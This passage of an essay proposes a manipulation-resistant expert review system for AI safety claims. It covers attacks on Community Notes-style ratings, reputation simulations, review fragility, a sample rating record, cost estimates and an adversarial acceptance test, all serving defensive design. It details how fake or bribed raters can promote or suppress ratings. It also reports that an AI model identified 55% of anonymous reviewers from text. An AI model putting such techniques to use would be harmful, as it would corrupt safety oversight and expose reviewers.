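Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, showed how attackers could imitate agreement between opposing camps. The attackers' accounts first rate old notes in ways that make some accounts look left-wing and others right-wing. Then they all rate the target note helpful. In a simulation, 100 accounts spread across most of the political range after rating 100 notes each.

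Among notes with below-median scores, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten such ratings to cross the threshold. Ten accounts at $3 a month and ten votes at five cents each would cost $30.50. That estimate leaves out X's other safeguards, such as checks for accounts that keep voting together.

As a further defence, X now asks some users to rate notes it has picked for them, and blocks a note if its score from those users is much lower than its overall score. If X asked a random 1% of users, the attackers would need 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to about $3,000. Random panels protect safety ratings in the same way.

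Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, because it changes the algorithm's estimate of the note's political position. A median avoids this flaw because adding a low rating never raises it.

Hiding a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes when about 12% of raters consistently gave low ratings to notes they thought helpful. In a stress test by Laprevotte, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted.

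Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its ratings are stronger than those of at least five earlier published notes, and would still be stronger after one more hostile rating of maximum strength. With this rule added to X's system, one account could suppress only 5.6% of its targets, but five accounts could promote 17.7% of theirs, up from 4.0% without it. The operator of a safety review system should be wary of this tradeoff, because wrongly endorsing a dangerous model is usually worse than wrongly doubting a safe one.

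### Whether agreement suits technical questions

Agreement between opposing camps shows that a judgement isn't merely partisan, but the judgement can still be wrong. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, says in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that systems like Community Notes assume agreement among diverse, well-meaning contributors is a reliable sign of accuracy. It also warns that reducing a society's disagreements to a single dimension can marginalise minorities.

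Safety claims involve some value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable. If people who fear catastrophe from AI and people who think those fears are exaggerated both find the evidence weak, readers can be fairly sure that ideology doesn't explain the result. But on technical questions, one group may know more. If three virologists can see that a test is flawed and four software engineers can't, a rule that requires the two groups to agree would discard the virologists' finding.

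The formula would also be hard to use because it needs many ratings from each person to estimate their viewpoint, and a safety reviewer might rate only a few claims a year. The operator would have to link all of a reviewer's ratings, which fresh anonymity is meant to prevent. X publishes its code and ratings, so anyone can estimate a user's political position. In a pool of 400 experts, a similar estimate could help identify a reviewer.

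*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a simpler rule, which ranks each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. An operator could group reviewers by their certified fields. But this gives every group a veto, so someone who bribed two of three biologists could block a sound claim. It would be better to publish each field's median next to the overall median and investigate large differences.

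### MagMell and the weakest signal

Another way to resist manipulation is to judge people by several signals and count only the worst. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) uses this idea in MagMell, a design for ranking scientists on an open network. Nobody has built MagMell, and all its results come from simulations with invented data.

MagMell's main signal is how much recognition an author's papers get. Others include how trusted the people giving that recognition are, how much of it comes from outside the author's community, and how often the author recognises those people's work in return. An attacker who creates fake accounts to praise their own papers gains recognition, but from untrusted people. The extra praise lowers the attacker's rank, because the lowest signal determines it.

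In the simulation, 100 recognitions from fake accounts raised a newcomer's rank by 34 percentage points when the system averaged the signals, but lowered it by 62 points when the system used the weakest signal. Under the weakest-signal rule, 100 recognitions from a collusion ring also lowered the newcomer's rank by 62 points. Small attacks could still work. Adding five AI-generated papers raised the attacker's rank by one to three points.

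A large coalition was harder to stop. When 5% of authors colluded, they ranked 34 points above honest authors of equal quality, because MagMell's test for suspicious behaviour was based partly on the colluders' own behaviour. With a fixed limit on returned favours, the colluders ranked 27 points below those honest authors.

This resistance makes the ranking of honest authors less accurate. Their rank correlated with their true quality at 0.51 under the weakest-signal rule, compared with 0.62 when the system averaged the signals. About 5% of honest accounts lost at least ten points and went to a human for examination. This happened to honest people with unusual habits, such as reading fast, nearly three times as often as to other honest people.

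The geometric mean, which multiplies the signals together and takes a root, gave a correlation of 0.57, and every tested attack lost rank under it. Prost therefore doesn't conclude that taking the weakest signal is the best rule.

In MagMell, people also stake their reputation when they praise or criticise a paper, and later readers' reactions settle who was right. Between 81% and 98% of honest criticisms were never settled, because hardly anyone read the criticised papers. In the default version, a criticised paper had 1.4 independent reads by the time of settlement, while an endorsed one had 79. Making everyone devote 15% of their reading to criticised papers still left 81% of criticisms unsettled, and reduced the correlation between rank and quality from 0.85 to 0.73.

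Prost suggests randomly chosen audit panels instead, but hasn't tested them. A safety operator that audits a random sample of claims would be taking much the same approach. It could also use the multiple signals as warnings that prompt a closer look. The signals shouldn't set experts' weights automatically, because an honest expert with unusual habits could lose influence.

### How much depends on one reviewer

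Even without an attack, a result can depend on who happened to be on the panel. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) estimated how close the decisions at the ICLR 2026 conference were, assuming that it accepted the 29% of papers with the highest average ratings. If one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper had moved their rating by one level, about 30% of the decisions would have flipped.

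One level is two points on ICLR's ten-point scale, so with about four reviews per paper, one reviewer changing a score by one level moves the average by half a point. Many papers are that close to the cut-off. Real decisions come from officials who also read the reviews, so the true share of decisions that would change could be higher or lower. The estimate also concerns yes-or-no decisions. A safety operator can avoid this problem by publishing a rating without a pass mark, unless a regulator or customer treats 0.5 as the line between safe and unsafe.

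Kitch and Shah also found that improving a paper's score on one quality raised its overall rating about three times as much when its other scores were high as when they were low, so reviewers don't simply add up the separate scores. This supports asking reviewers to rate the safety claim as a whole instead of calculating an overall rating from their scores for its parts.

An operator can show how fragile a combined rating is by adding Laprevotte's hostile rating and recalculating. Adding another 0.95 to the seven ratings raises the plain median only from 0.30 to 0.325. But if the new rating has weight 2, the capped weighted median rises from 0.35 to 0.95, so readers shouldn't rely on the weighted figure alone.

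### What to publish

A single number would hide most of what readers need. Here is an invented record for the same seven ratings.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | In ordinary use, the filter blocks at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. |
| Rating | Median 0.30, or 0.35 with weights capped at 2 |
| Spread | Five ratings between 0.20 and 0.35, and two at 0.95 |
| Reviewers | Seven, drawn from 100 eligible people in model evaluation; one has worked for a competitor |
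| Depth of checks | Two reran the public tests; five checked the documents |
| Main reason | The test prompts were all in English. |
| Minority reason | The two highest raters think the filter works equally well in other languages. |
| Access limits | Nobody saw the private prompts or the filter's logs. |
| Effect of one more 0.95 | Plain median 0.325; weighted median 0.95 |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or when the developer changes the model or filter |

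The spread shows that the panel split into two groups, which the median alone would hide. The minority's reason lets readers judge whether the two high raters noticed something the others missed. Those two raters rely on a testable assumption, so the operator should ask an evaluator with access to try the filter in other languages.

The record shouldn't show which reviewer did which check, since that would help identify reviewers. When a rating expires, the operator should mark it "expired" and keep it visible. Otherwise a developer could go on quoting a favourable rating for a model that has changed.

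### Staff time for one claim

The estimate below is for a panel of seven reviewing one claim. The reviewers' hours are based on the earlier assumptions, and the other figures are guesses.

| Task | Staff hours | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the statements and handling the developer's comments | 12 | |
| Checking conflicts and drawing the panel | 3 | |
| First-round reviews, 16 hours each | | 112 |
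| Second round, two hours each | | 14 |
| Having another expert repeat one review | | 16 |
| Sorting ten objections | 10 | |
| Writing and checking the panel summary | 4 | 1.75 |
| Legal reading | 3 | |
| Combining ratings, publishing and answering complaints | 6 | |
| Total | 38 | 143.75 |

If everyone is paid $100 an hour, the 182 hours cost about $18,200. The $6,000 contribution to a legal defence fund raises the total to about $24,200. Fifty claims a year would need 1,900 staff hours, roughly one full-time employee, in addition to the people who issue credentials, run the software and protect the data.

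The result depends mostly on how long a review takes. Just reading 100,000 words once takes seven hours at 238 words a minute, the speed Prost uses. If reviewers needed only eight hours each, about the median at The Unjournal, the total would fall to 118 hours. A review as thorough as that of DeepMind's scheming case would take about four person-months by itself.

### An acceptance test

Before publishing ratings of real claims, the operator should let outsiders attack the whole system. The Oversight Board gave Meta similar advice, that it should hold off in countries with repressive governments until it can show evidence that its protections for contributors' privacy have been adversarially tested. The pass marks below are illustrative, and no study supports these exact numbers.

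| Test | What the testers do | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Planted claims | Submit 12 false and 8 sound claims about invented models | Medians below 0.5 for at least 10 false claims and above 0.5 for at least 6 sound ones |
| Hired attackers | Spend $100,000 on fake credentials, bribes and AI-written reviews to change the ratings | No rating moves by more than 0.10, and reviewers report at least 30% of bribe offers |
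| Naming reviewers | Spend $10,000 trying to identify the reviewers from published material, with ten guesses for each of the 140 seats | Correct for at most 20 seats |
| Audit of the operator | Recalculate the ratings, search its records and trace its income | All 20 ratings match, no record links a name to a review, and no developer money bypasses the common pool |

**Planted claims.** Only the auditor should know which claims are false. With these pass marks, a system that catches 90% of false claims would pass this part of the test 89% of the time, and one that catches 60% would pass 8%.

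Hired attackers test the ratings by controlling some reviewer accounts and bribing others. Reviewers must agree when they join that some bribe offers will be tests. After the test, the attackers tell the auditor which accounts they controlled or bribed, and the auditor recalculates each rating without those accounts. In the panel of seven, the two attackers moved the rating from 0.30 to 0.35 with capped weights and to 0.95 without the cap, so the panel would pass only with the cap.

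At the earlier prices, $100,000 would buy four or five experts in a pool of 60. A large developer could spend far more, so passing the test would show only that cheaper attacks are likely to fail.

**Naming reviewers.** Each reviewer privately checks whether her name is among the testers' ten guesses for her seat and sends the auditor an anonymous yes or no. The testers then delete their lists. If each field has 100 reviewers, random guessing would be right for about 14 of the 140 seats. A system that published reviews in full would probably fail this test, since Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of unpublished ICML reviews from the text alone.

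Someone other than the operator should choose the operator's auditor, and the operator should not be able to veto the audit report. The auditor should also check that an outside witness watched each panel being drawn, because an operator that can choose who is on the panels can control the ratings.

Rating the 20 test claims would cost about $364,000, and the attackers' and testers' budgets would bring the total to $474,000, excluding the auditor's fee. A new operator could save money by starting with the naming test and the audit, which can use a handful of practice claims. If the system fails any part, the operator should fix the fault and repeat that part with new claims. The operator should also repeat the naming test whenever a much stronger AI model comes out.
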